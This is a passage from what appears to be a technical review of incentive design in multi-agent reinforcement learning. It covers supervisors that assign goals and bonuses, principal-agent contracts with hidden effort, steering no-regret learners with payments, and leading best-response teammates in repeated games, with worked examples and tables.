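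This is encouraging for managing agents with unfamiliar policies, but it does not show that a bonus can persuade a trained agent to change goals. Each worker had trained on a single goal with varying rewards and never had to choose between goals. An offer for a different goal would have been unlike any input in its training. The supervisor could succeed just by discovering which goal each worker had learned and assigning that one. A test of the bonuses would need workers that are competent at several goals, prefer some to others, and have experience switching goals when the offer was good enough.

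### How far the results can be trusted

*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 survey, concludes that the M³RL supervisor can estimate workers' minds and motivate them to do tasks they do not prefer. The claim about motivation has good support within these simulations, but the evidence that the supervisor estimates minds is indirect, since it can earn a high reward without an accurate picture of each worker. Shu and Tian show that the mind tracker improves results, but do not report how often a person could read the correct preference or skill from its summaries.

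The workers were also unusually easy to manage. Each had one favourite goal and valued the rest equally, except in the test with several bonus levels. The highest bonus was always enough to make a worker switch goals, so the supervisor never had to find out whether it could offer enough. Workers did not bargain and could not collude. In a team that did both, the only two workers able to dig stone might refuse the lower bonus until the supervisor raised it.

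The workers were also scripted to go to the nearest resource that no other worker was collecting, or to a workstation if it was free. This avoided much of the interference that made the mobile-network controllers hard to direct. The supervisor had to decide who should do what, but did not have to keep workers from undoing one another's work.

The manager also has the advantage of observing results perfectly. It always knows whether a worker has dug up the stone, and pays the bonus only if it has. If the manager saw only the "collect" action, it could mistake an unskilled worker's attempt for success, pay the bonus and give the worker a better record, which would make it more likely to hire that worker for the same job again. M³RL has no way to correct such mistakes, and nobody has tested how many it could tolerate.

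The number of training episodes required may be the largest obstacle to using the method outside a simulation. Four of the 40 workers are present at a time, so each takes part in one episode in ten. By the time skills first changed in the adaptation test, each worker had completed about 10,000 episodes. A network operator could not run that many trials on live customers, so it would first have to train the supervisor in a simulation, with simulated workers that resemble the real ones closely enough. The tests with unseen workers are only partial evidence that this would work, because those workers followed the same script as the ones in training.

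### Replications and successors

Shu and Tian released their code, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication. AT-MARL reuses the architecture for obedient workers, so it does not test the bonuses. More recent work has studied parts of the problem separately.

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the closest successor, SWM-AP, which is designed to reduce the number of real trials. It learns a model of how a population will respond and trains the supervisor partly on episodes simulated with that model. One tracker infers each agent's hidden traits from a complete episode. A second learns to match those inferences using only the part of the episode seen so far, since the supervisor has no more than that while the agents are acting. SWM-AP groups agents into teams, chooses sites for facilities or sets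 tax rates, instead of assigning individual goals or bonuses. It aims to maximise the agents' total welfare, not the supervisor's profit.

In the largest facility test, with 32 agents, SWM-AP reached the target reward of 6.43 in about 275,000 training steps. The three standard reinforcement learning methods compared with it needed between 301,000 and 434,000. Its final reward was 6.62, compared with 6.57 for the best alternative, but each figure had a spread of 0.06 over only three runs. The reduction in training steps is therefore more convincing than the increase in final reward, but needing 9 per cent fewer steps than the best alternative would not make real-world trials practical. Zhang and colleagues did not include M³RL in the comparison.

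The researchers did check whether the trackers had identified the agents' traits. In the team-building task, the tracker for complete episodes could distinguish the four types of agent, but it made a noticeable number of mistakes. Late in an episode, it could predict what would happen next from the agents' recent positions, so knowing their types would have improved its predictions little. When the researchers trained the tracker only on opening positions, which gave few such clues, it identified the types more accurately. M³RL's mind tracker also learns by predicting behaviour, so it too could learn to predict from recent behaviour without identifying the agents' traits.

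*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, published in 2026, has a supervisor assign each task to one agent to maximise $r-\lambda w$, where r is the expected reward from that agent, w is an "alignment cost" for giving it the task, and λ sets the weight on w. This resembles M³RL's value minus bonus, but the supervisor cannot change an agent's behaviour by choosing a larger w and can only pick a different agent. The approach suits a supervisor that has many agents to choose from but cannot offer them bonuses.

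*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) keeps the payments but replaces the fixed bonus for a named goal with a share of the reward the agent earns. Agents can reject a contract if they expect to lose by it. A share is simpler to set than a separate bonus for every goal, but the supervisor has to observe the agents' rewards, which M³RL does not require. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) addresses what to offer a worker whose beliefs about the environment differ from the supervisor's, a question Shu and Tian left for future work.

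*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of the manager's job, which also includes breaking a project into tasks and adapting the plan as work proceeds. Its formal model gives each worker its own reward, so a worker may put its own tasks ahead of the project. The paper describes a manager that can assign tasks, change the plan, inspect work and send messages, but not pay workers to change their priorities.

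## Payments to workers that plan ahead or keep learning

The workers in M³RL choose which goal to pursue but not how hard to try, and they consider only the current contract. A worker that plans ahead may save its effort, or weigh that contract against those it expects later. A worker that is still learning may keep responding to a payment after the supervisor has withdrawn it.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

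If a supervisor can see what a worker achieves but not how hard it tried, economists call the worker's choice a hidden action. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. The worker can make an effort, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. It can also make no effort, which costs nothing and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the supervisor. The supervisor can't pay for effort, so it promises a payment b for success. The worker makes the effort if

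$$0.9\,b-0.8\ge 0.1\,b$$

which requires b to be at least 1. At exactly 1 the worker is indifferent, and by the usual convention it then does what the supervisor wants.

| Payment for success | Worker's choice | Supervisor's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effort | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | No effort | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | No effort | 0.06 |
| 1 | Effort | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | Effort | 0.49 |

A payment of 1 roughly triples the supervisor's gain, but a smaller payment is worse than none, because the supervisor pays for successes that would have happened by luck anyway. Since the gain jumps sharply at 1, underpaying by 0.01 reduces it by 0.44, while overpaying by 0.01 reduces it by only about 0.01.

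The worker expects to receive 0.9 for an effort that costs it 0.8. If the supervisor could see the effort, it could pay 0.8 for it and expect to gain 0.6. The worker keeps the extra 0.1 because it would collect the payment one time in ten even if it idled, and effort has to leave it at least as well off. A supervisor that could impose fines would recover the 0.1 by paying 0.9 for success and charging 0.1 for failure. Contract models usually rule out fines, a condition known as limited liability.

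If effort costs c and raises the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the smallest payment for success that will induce effort is $c/(p_1-p_0)$. If effort in the example raised the chance of success only to 50 per cent, the supervisor would have to pay 2, which is more than success is worth to it, so it would do better to pay nothing and accept the lower chance of success. With more than two possible outcomes, the supervisor can use linear programming to find the cheapest payments that get the worker to choose each action, and then pick the action that leaves it the largest gain.

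### Contracts over many steps

Ivanov and colleagues extend this to a principal-agent Markov decision process, in which the supervisor offers a new contract at every step. The supervisor observes the state s and promises a payment b(o) for each possible outcome o. The worker sees the state and the contract and chooses an action a, which the supervisor does not see. The action affects the outcome, and the outcome affects the next state. The two parties receive

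$$\text{worker: } r(s,a)+b(o)\qquad\qquad\text{supervisor: } r^p(s,o)-b(o)$$

where r is the worker's own reward, usually a cost, and $r^p$ is what the outcome is worth to the supervisor.

Suppose the project in the example has two stages. Success in the first stage leads to a left branch and failure to a right branch, and the second stage has the same costs and chances on both. Working backwards, the supervisor should pay 1 for success in the second stage, which gives it 0.5 and the worker 0.1 on either branch. The worker therefore has no reason to prefer one branch, so the supervisor has to pay 1 for success in the first stage as well. Over the whole project, the supervisor expects 1 and the worker 0.2.

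The supervisor could do slightly better by threatening to pay nothing on the right-hand branch. The worker would then expect 0.1 on the left and nothing on the right, so first-stage success would be worth an extra 0.1 to it, and a payment of 0.9 would be enough. The supervisor's total would rise to about 1.06. (Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04, which leaves out the chance of a lucky success on the right.) But the threat is not credible, because even a worker that makes the effort lands on the right-hand branch one time in ten, and the supervisor would then gain 0.5 by paying and only 0.16 by carrying out the threat.

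A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, because each party's policy must make the best choice available to it from every state the project could reach, including states it should rarely reach. Ivanov and colleagues prefer it to an equilibrium with threats partly because learning agents make mistakes, and a supervisor that refused to pay after every mistake would harm itself as well as the worker. They also show that the supervisor gains nothing from threats when it can see the worker's actions, because it then reimburses the worker exactly, and the worker expects no later surplus that the supervisor could threaten to withhold.

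To find the equilibrium, they alternate between the two parties:

1. Start with any payments, such as zero everywhere.
2. Find the worker's best policy, given the supervisor's current payments. This policy has to say how the worker would respond to any contract in the current step, not only the one on offer.
3. Find the supervisor's best payments, given the worker's responses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the payments stop changing.

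The algorithm finishes in at most T+1 rounds, where T is the number of the last step, counting from zero. Nothing follows the last step, so the worker's response to a contract there depends only on that contract, and the supervisor sets the correct payments for that step in the first round. In the second round, the worker knows what the last step is worth, so its responses in the step before are correct, and so are the supervisor's payments there. Each further round settles one earlier step, back to the first. If the project has no last step, this argument doesn't apply, and Ivanov and colleagues show that the algorithm may never settle.

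### What happened when the supervisor learned its contracts

When one party's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Ivanov and colleagues could therefore use Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run value of each action in each state. Their supervisor estimates how much it would gain from each action the worker might take, picks the best one, and solves a linear program to find the cheapest payments that would make the worker choose it.

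Their first experiment used tree-shaped projects with ten levels and 1,023 states. At each state the worker chose between a free action and a costly one. The costly action led to a valuable outcome 90 per cent of the time and the free one 10 per cent of the time. The researchers drew the costs and values at random, and the best policy paid for effort in about 60 per cent of states. They tested the trained supervisor with a worker that always responded perfectly to its contracts. In three trees, with five runs on each, the supervisor's return was about 2 per cent below the optimum. It chose the right action to pay for in only about 90 per cent of states, so most of its errors were probably in states it rarely reached or where the choice made little difference.

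In the second experiment, a supervisor wanted to maximise two workers' combined reward while paying them as little as possible. The workers played the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Selfish players take any coin they can reach, even if it would be worth more to the other player. The supervisor recommended an action to each player and paid it for following the recommendation. The payment was the difference between the long-run value of the player's best alternative and that of the recommended action. This is the smallest sufficient bonus from earlier, calculated over the rest of the game.

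On a 7×7 grid with games of 50 steps, the supervisor found a plan that matched the reward of fully cooperative players, with payments totalling just over 30 per cent of that reward. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new players from scratch and offered them these payments. They followed 80 to 90 per cent of the recommendations, and their combined reward stayed close to the optimum.

This was compared with a simple hand-written scheme that gave each player a fixed share of what the other earned. The share was set so that the total subsidy was the same, but the players' combined reward was much lower. The fixed share paid too much in some situations and too little in others, and when it paid too little, the players went back to taking each other's coins.

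The supervisor did worse on a smaller 3×3 grid. It again estimated that about 30 per cent would be enough, but the new players fell short of the optimum, and the fixed-share scheme did just as well. The players had found policies that earned them 5 to 10 per cent more than following the recommendations. Ivanov and colleagues suspect a shortcut in training, which assumed that a player would follow either every recommendation in a game or none. They then raised the payments by 10 per cent of the combined reward, which they call nudging. The players then reached the optimum and followed about 90 per cent of recommendations, up from 80. The fixed-share scheme still fell short with the same increase.

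Such a margin makes sense because underpaying costs much more than overpaying. Ivanov and colleagues also calculate that if the supervisor's estimate of the worker's long-run values could be wrong by up to E, the recommended action has to beat every alternative by at least 2E to guarantee the worker's compliance. When the supervisor sees only outcomes, a margin of 2E can cost much more than 2E, because an extra payment for success also makes the other actions more attractive. The cost is highest when different actions tend to lead to the same outcomes.

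These results depend on information that a supervisor of unknown workers would not have. The supervisor needs the worker's own estimate of each action's long-term value to calculate the payments. Ivanov and colleagues gave the supervisor access to this estimate during training. They suggest that a neural network could learn the payments without it, but did not try this. The new players in the Coin Game kept their estimates private, but they had the same rewards as the training players and learned by a similar method in the same environment, so the estimates from training were a good guide to theirs. They also learned with the payments already in place. A frozen worker from another developer might have quite different rewards and might never have encountered a contract.

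### Promises that influence workers at little cost

The Coin Game supervisor wanted each player to prefer the recommended action whatever the other player did. Ensuring this need not be expensive. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) shows that a supervisor can sometimes get the behaviour it wants by promising payments that it never has to make.

In their example, two workers each choose between a fast line and a slow line, such as two communication links. A worker alone on the fast line gets 6, and one alone on the slow line gets 4. If they share a line, each gets half. The supervisor wants them to use different lines. It promises worker 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast line, and promises worker 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow line. Each cell shows what worker 1 gets, then what worker 2 gets:

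| | Worker 2 chooses fast | Worker 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 chooses fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Worker 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Worker 1 now does better on the fast line whatever worker 2 does, getting either 13 instead of 4 or 6 instead of 2. Worker 2 does better on the slow line, getting either 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6. They choose different lines, and the supervisor pays nothing.

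An ordinary bonus for an assigned goal would have cost more. The supervisor would have to offer worker 2 just over 4 to make the slow line its better choice in every case, because when worker 1 chooses slow, worker 2 gets 6 on the fast line and 2 on the slow one. Worker 1 would need just over 1 to choose the fast line in every case. The supervisor would pay more than 5 in every round, because an ordinary bonus depends only on what one worker does. The promises in the table protect each worker in case the other does not play its part, and they cost nothing if both do.

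Monderer and Tennenholtz call this k-implementation, where k is the most the supervisor has to pay if every worker avoids dominated choices, meaning choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For a particular combination of choices z, the lowest possible k is

$$k(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{y}\,U_i(y,z_{-i})-U_i(z)\Big]$$

where $U_i$ is worker i's payoff, y is any choice open to that worker, and $z_{-i}$ means that everyone else does what the supervisor wants. Each term is the most that a worker could gain by being the only one to deviate. If no worker could gain anything, z is a Nash equilibrium and costs nothing to implement. No other combination is free.

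Ivanov and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to illustrate a case where the supervisor has to pay for cooperation. Two workers get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each worker would gain 1 by defecting from a cooperative partner, so the supervisor has to pay each of them 1 when both cooperate, for a total of 2. These payments aren't enough on their own, because mutual defection would still be an equilibrium and learning workers might settle there. The supervisor also has to promise 2 to a worker that cooperates alone, but it doesn't have to pay this if both cooperate.

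The supervisor has to know the workers' payoffs to calculate the promises, and it has to be able to see what the workers do. The workers also have to believe that it will pay. If one of these conditions fails, a promise that should never fall due can become very expensive. Suppose worker 2 is an old program that ignores payments and always uses the fast line. The supervisor then owes worker 1 a payment of 10 every round for crowding onto the same line.

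Generous promises may also encourage collusion. With promises of 10, the workers would get a total of 16 if both used the fast line, compared with 10 if they did what the supervisor wants. They could agree to crowd the fast line and split the proceeds. Promises of just over 1 to worker 1 and just over 4 to worker 2 would have the same effect on workers that choose independently. The workers would also gain nothing by colluding, since they would then get a total of at most a little over 8 from sharing a line.

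### Steering workers whose learning rules are unknown

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the workers see at once which choice is best. Workers that learn by trial and error change their policies gradually, so a supervisor may have to make the promised payments many times before their behaviour changes. Researchers call this use of payments steering. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies it in a game called Stag Hunt. Two workers get 5 each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both gather food. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the gatherer gets 4.

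Hunting is the better choice only if the other worker hunts more than two-thirds of the time. Two workers that start out mostly gathering will therefore learn to gather even more. If the supervisor promised to pay a lone hunter just over 2, hunting would be the better choice whatever the other worker did, but the supervisor would have to pay often at first. Once both workers hunt more than two-thirds of the time, their own rewards lead them towards hunting every time, and the supervisor can stop paying.

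How much to pay, and for how long, depends on how the workers learn. Huang and colleagues assume that a worker's next policy depends only on its current policy and the rewards on offer, including the supervisor's payments. The supervisor does not know the rule that connects them, but it has a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. It can simulate every candidate as often as it likes, but it has only one attempt with the real workers and cannot reset them. It therefore prepares a strategy that sets each payment according to how the workers have responded so far. The strategy aims for the best average over all the candidates of

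$$\beta\times(\text{value of the workers' final policies})-(\text{total payments})$$

where β sets how much the result matters compared with its cost.

If the list is short, the supervisor can keep track of how probable each candidate is. Huang and colleagues tested this in Stag Hunt with workers that learned at one of two average speeds, over 500 steps and from 25 different starting points. Each entry shows how often the workers ended up close enough to the best outcome, and the total payments:

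| Supervisor's strategy | Slower workers | Faster workers |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slower workers | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Designed for faster workers | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Works out the speed as it goes | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

A supervisor that wrongly expected fast learners nearly always failed, and one that wrongly expected slow learners paid 46 per cent more than it needed to. The adaptive strategy avoided most of this overpayment but still failed with about one in eight groups of slower workers.

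For longer lists, Huang and colleagues have the supervisor first choose payments that will reveal how the workers learn, then pick the most likely candidate and steer as if it were correct. In their test, ten workers all had to choose the same action for the supervisor to gain anything. Some workers were "avaricious" and learned more slowly when payments were high, which prolonged the payments. Each worker could be one of three types, so the list had 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Small payments would not have distinguished the types, because avaricious workers behaved normally until the payments reached a certain level. With well-chosen payments, the supervisor identified the workers' types almost perfectly after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. The supervisor then did nearly as well as one that had known the types from the start. Identification was made easier because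 the supervisor could observe a sample of each worker's learning rate at every step.

The method assumes that the supervisor knows the game and the workers' rewards, and is uncertain only about how they learn. Policy teaching makes roughly the reverse assumption, that the supervisor knows how the worker plans but not its rewards. In most of the experiments, the supervisor also saw the workers' complete policies. In one exception, it saw only the recent movements of neural networks playing Stag Hunt on a grid and still steered them successfully, although it had trained with the correct learning rule.

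Huang and colleagues also judge the supervisor only by the workers' policies at the end of the steering period. Their method allows a target that is not an equilibrium, but workers that keep learning may drift away from it when the payments stop.

### How large a budget steering needs

A supervisor may not even have a list of possible learning rules. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) makes the much weaker assumption that workers are no-regret learners. A worker's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single choice in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls towards zero, however the payments and the other workers behave. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, with total regret growing roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. A frozen worker that does not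 respond to payments generally lacks it, because it can pass up the same bonus in every round.

With no limit on payments, the supervisor could buy any outcome, but Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed total budget, however large, can guarantee success. Their proof uses a game like Stag Hunt with a good and a bad equilibrium. The workers play the bad equilibrium except in rounds when the supervisor's offers make it unattractive. In those rounds, they choose actions that cost the supervisor more than half a unit. With a budget of B, this can happen at most 2B times before the money runs out, and the workers then return to the bad equilibrium for good. Their total regret stays small enough for them to count as no-regret learners.

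This does not contradict the Stag Hunt results of Huang and colleagues, whose supervisor succeeded with limited spending. Their workers follow a predictable rule and keep moving towards the better equilibrium once the supervisor has moved them far enough in that direction, whereas no-regret learners may behave in any way that keeps their regret low, including waiting for the budget to run out.

The supervisor can succeed if its total budget grows over time, even if the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose all the workers' own rewards are between 0 and 1, and the supervisor wants a particular equilibrium. In every round, it pays each worker that plays its part a small bonus α, plus an extra 1 if any other worker deviates. The extra payment works like Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises and makes the desired action at least as good as any other, whatever the other workers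 do. The bonus α breaks ties, where a no-regret learner might otherwise choose a different action.

A worker now loses at least α with every deviation. If two workers each accumulate no more than 100 units of regret over 10,000 rounds and α is 0.1, each can deviate in at most 1,000 rounds. The average payment to each is then at most 0.2 per round: 0.1 for the bonus and 0.1 for the rounds in which the other deviates. A larger bonus allows fewer deviations but costs more. With the best choice of α, both the average payment and the frequency of deviations shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, where T is the number of rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment still grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$.

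The result is weaker for games with several steps, where the supervisor usually sees only what the workers did and not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues describe a Stag Hunt for n workers in which only rare situations let the supervisor encourage a lone hunter without also paying for successful hunts. The bonus in those situations has to exceed n/2 to have any effect, so a large enough team will need more than any fixed limit on individual payments allows.

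| Supervisor's budget | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Fixed total | Nothing, in some games |
| Fixed limit per round, single-step game or complete policies visible | Steering, with average payments shrinking as $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Fixed limit per round, several steps, only the workers' actual moves visible | Nothing, in some games |
| Limit per round growing as $T^{1/8}$, several steps, only actual moves visible | Steering, with average payments shrinking as $T^{-1/8}$ |

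### Steering workers with unknown preferences

The 2023 results assume that the supervisor knows the workers' rewards. If it doesn't, it can't learn them from no-regret learners by using the series of rising and falling offers described earlier, because these workers' behaviour depends on their whole history. After a long period of good luck, for example, a worker can make poor choices for many rounds and still have low regret, so its response to the current offer may not reflect its preferences.

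*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, offers a way around this. The supervisor plays against the worker, choosing payments that keep the worker's total reward as low as possible. If the worker mostly collects wood, the supervisor lowers the payment for wood relative to stone. If the worker switches to stone, the supervisor does the opposite. Over time, the average payments cancel out the worker's preferences. For example, if wood is worth 1 more to the worker than stone, the average payment for stone ends up 1 higher than the payment for wood. The supervisor can then infer the worker's preferences from its own payments. With several workers, it also sends them private signals that let it study one worker at a time.

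Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any no-regret learners, and they use it to steer workers without knowing their rewards in advance. After subtracting payments, the average result approaches the best that a supervisor with full knowledge of the game could achieve. However, the number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of combinations of actions. Eight workers with eight options each have almost 17 million combinations, so the guarantee has little practical use for a team of that size.

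Their supervisor also sees which action every worker takes in a single-step game. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the approach to games with several steps, where the supervisor sees only the final outcome of each round. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had left open the problem of finding and steering towards the best equilibrium in this setting, even for a supervisor that knew the rewards. Yorulmaz and Başar's supervisor knows the rules of the game and its own aims, and learns the differences in value between the workers' options by repeatedly narrowing the range of possibilities. It alternates between learning, calculating the best equilibrium and steering towards it, using recommendations as well as payments. With high probability, the gap between the workers' behaviour and the target shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds,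 but average payments shrink only as $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the payments takes about 256 times as many rounds.

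## Coordinating teammates without authority to assign goals

A supervisor that cannot assign goals or promise bonuses can still work alongside the other agents and influence them through its own actions. It has to plan for how each teammate will react and recognise those it cannot usefully work with.

### Leading a teammate one move at a time

Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, study a leader and a teammate who repeatedly choose actions at the same moment and share the payoff. In their main example, each has three actions:

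| | Teammate: column 1 | Teammate: column 2 | Teammate: column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: row 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader: row 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader: row 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The teammate might be an old trading program that a firm depends on and cannot modify. It expects the leader to repeat its last action and chooses the best reply to that, so row 1 leads to column 1 in the next round, row 2 to column 2 and row 3 to column 3. The two have settled on row 1 and column 1, which has a payoff of 25. Row 3 and column 3 would give 40, but the leader cannot ask the teammate to switch, and the teammate will choose column 3 only after the leader has played row 3.

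If the leader moves straight to row 3, the teammate is still on column 1, so the first round gives no reward. The leader can instead go through row 2, which gives a reward of 10 and brings the teammate to column 2 before the leader moves to row 3.

| Leader's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in row 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Jump to row 3 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
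| Go through row 2 | 10 | 33 | 40 | 83 |

Both routes yield 40 in every later round, so the total from the route through row 2 stays 3 higher than the total from the jump. If only two rounds remained, the leader should stay where it is.

For larger games, Stone and colleagues work backwards from the best cell. Let C(a) be the total the team will still lose after the leader plays a, compared with earning the highest payoff m* in every round:

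$$C(a)=\min_{a'}\left[\,m^*-M(a',BR(a))+C(a')\,\right]$$

Here M is the payoff matrix, BR(a) is the teammate's reply to a, and a′ is the leader's next action. Once the leader has played row 3, it loses nothing more. After row 2, moving to row 3 loses 7. After row 1, moving directly to row 3 loses 40, while going through row 2 loses 30 and then 7, for a total of 37. The leader never needs to repeat an action on the best route, because it could skip the steps between the two occurrences.

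Indirect routes are much more common in large games than in small ones. Stone and colleagues found that 44 of 1,000 random 3×3 games had at least one starting cell from which an indirect route was best, compared with 928 of 1,000 random 10×10 games. None of the 10×10 games needed a route longer than five rounds, including the opening round.

A teammate with a longer memory can reverse the leader's choice. Suppose it looks at the leader's last three actions and replies to that mixture. The leader must now play row 3 twice before the teammate switches to column 3, which costs 95 in total if the opening round in the first cell is included. Going through row 2 takes two rounds there and three in row 3 before the teammate reaches column 3, at a cost of 96, so the jump is now slightly better. (The paper prints 106 for the second route, apparently because it adds the opening round's payoff of 25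 instead of its cost of 15.)

Longer memories also make planning much harder. In under 30 seconds on a 1 GHz laptop, the algorithm solved 60×60 games when the teammate remembered one action, but only 4×4 games when it remembered five. Agmon and Stone (2012) prove in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* that planning for teammates with longer memories is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

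If the teammate sometimes acts at random, the leader should consider every payoff in a row, not only the highest. In one of Stone and colleagues' 4×4 games, the leader should aim for a payoff of 100 when 30 per cent of the teammate's actions are random. At 40 per cent, it should aim for a payoff of 99 in another row, where the other payoffs are higher on average.

A leader can also use its actions to teach. Stone and colleagues (2010) describe a game that Stone and Kraus analysed, in which a teacher and a learner take turns choosing among three options with uncertain payoffs. Only the teacher knows the average payoffs. The learner cannot use the best option, and picks whichever of the other two has had the higher average payoff so far.

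Suppose the teacher's best option pays 10 on average. The learner has two options. One always pays 5, and the other pays 2 or 14 with equal probability. The learner has seen the second option once, when it paid 2, so it avoids that option. If the teacher tries the second option instead of its own best one, it gives up 2 on average. But half the time the option pays 14, and the learner switches to it, gaining an average of 3 more per turn. The demonstration is worthwhile if the learner has at least two turns left.

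### When the teammate's payoffs differ

With shared payoffs, the teammate has no reason to leave the best cell once it gets there. If the teammate has its own payoffs, the leader's favourite cell may be one that the teammate will not stay in. Suppose the leader's payoffs are the same as before, but these are the teammate's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
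| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 18 | 15 |

The teammate now replies to row 3 with column 2, so a leader that stays in row 3 gets 33 per round instead of 40. The leader can raise its average to 35 by alternating between rows 2 and 3. After the leader plays row 2, the teammate replies with column 3 in the next round, when the leader moves to row 3 and collects 40. The teammate then replies to row 3 with column 2, while the leader returns to row 2 and collects 30.

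Alternating gives the leader an average of 35, but it cuts the teammate's average from 18 to 10. The leader is exploiting a teammate that considers only the previous round. If the teammate responded to the last two rounds together, it would settle on column 3, and alternating would give the leader only 25.

A leader able to pay the teammate could do better by promising it just over 3 for choosing column 3 when the leader is in row 3. The leader would keep almost 37 per round, and the teammate would get slightly more than 18. Without payments, the leader can only choose among the replies the teammate already wants to give.

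The leader can still plan in such games if it knows how the teammate replies in each situation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that when the other players remember a fixed number of rounds, a player always has a best strategy that depends only on those same rounds. The leader therefore has a finite number of situations to plan for.

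*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) looks for actions that both sides will want to keep repeating. In its "reciprocal best response", a player chooses a good reply to the other's current action, and that reply makes the current action the other's best choice. Row 3 and column 2 form such a pair in the example, with a payoff of 33 for the leader and 18 for the teammate. Such replies exist at any Nash equilibrium but not from every position.

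### More than one follower

A leader with a single teammate and shared payoffs can always reach the best cell. Agmon and Stone show that this fails with two teammates, even if everybody shares the payoff. In their example, each agent has two actions:

| First teammate | Second teammate | Payoff if the leader plays 1 | Payoff if the leader plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
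| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

All three agents start with action 1. The leader can raise the payoff from 5 to 8 by switching, but the team then gets stuck at 8 because either teammate would lower the payoff by switching alone, and each expects the other not to switch. Reaching 20 requires both teammates to switch, and the leader cannot get either to switch first.

A small payment would solve the problem if the teammates responded to it. Once the leader has switched, a promise of just over 2 would make action 2 the better choice for the second teammate. The first teammate would see this and follow, because 20 is more than 6. The leader would have to pay twice, because the second teammate moves before seeing the first one follow.

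When the best result is out of reach, Agmon and Stone's leader looks for the best set of joint actions that it can reach and keep repeating, then for the route there that loses the least payoff. Adding leaders can help, but in some games with two or more best-responding teammates, no number of leaders can reach the best result. A change in the teammates' memory can make the best result reachable or unreachable.

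The leader may not know what kind of teammate it has. Agmon and Stone consider three types: one that replies to the leader's last action, one that tries to lead and expects the leader to follow, and one that tries to lead and expects the leader to go straight to the best cell. In a 5×5 game where the three types are equally likely, planning for the first type has an expected cost of 14, and the cost is at most 17 if the leader is wrong. Planning for a teammate that goes straight to the best cell has almost the same expected cost, 14.6, but the cost can reach 22 if the leader is wrong. Planning for one that expects the leader to follow is worst on both measures, at 18.6 and 28.

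### Choosing when to cooperate

These leaders know their teammates' payoffs, or at least know that their own are the same. An agent joining an unfamiliar team may first have to find out whether its teammates share any of its goals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues address this problem with GRILL (Goal selection by RL with Imitation for Low-Level control), the method used in the earlier example of agents that collect apples and oranges.

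They call a goal worthwhile if it would reward the agent and the agent has some way of reaching it:

$$W=E\cap(T\cup S)$$

An agent's goals are those that reward it. If all of them also reward at least one teammate, all are worthwhile. If only some do, the agent should avoid any others that it can't reach alone. If none do, only the goals it can reach alone are worthwhile.

GRILL learns how to reach goals separately from which goals to choose, since walking to an apple and picking it takes the same actions whoever wants the apple. Training has two stages:

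1. *Actions.* Taylor-Davies and colleagues record simple scripted agents and divide the recordings into short stretches, each covering the pursuit of one goal. A network gives each stretch a label, then uses the label to predict the agent's actions and where it ends up. Nobody tells the network what the goals are, so it has to discover labels that help it predict. The part that predicts actions becomes a goal-conditioned policy.
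2. *Goals.* A second policy learns by reinforcement which label to choose. It takes account of the positions of the agents and items and of a noisy cue about what the teammate wants.

The researchers tested GRILL in two grid worlds, each with one teammate. In the reaching task, two agents earn 1 each if they meet at a corner that both value, and either can earn 0.2 by going to the centre alone. In the foraging task, the agents collect three kinds of fruit, some too heavy for one agent. The comparison included a standard reinforcement learning method and two methods designed to model teammates, with 20 training runs for each.

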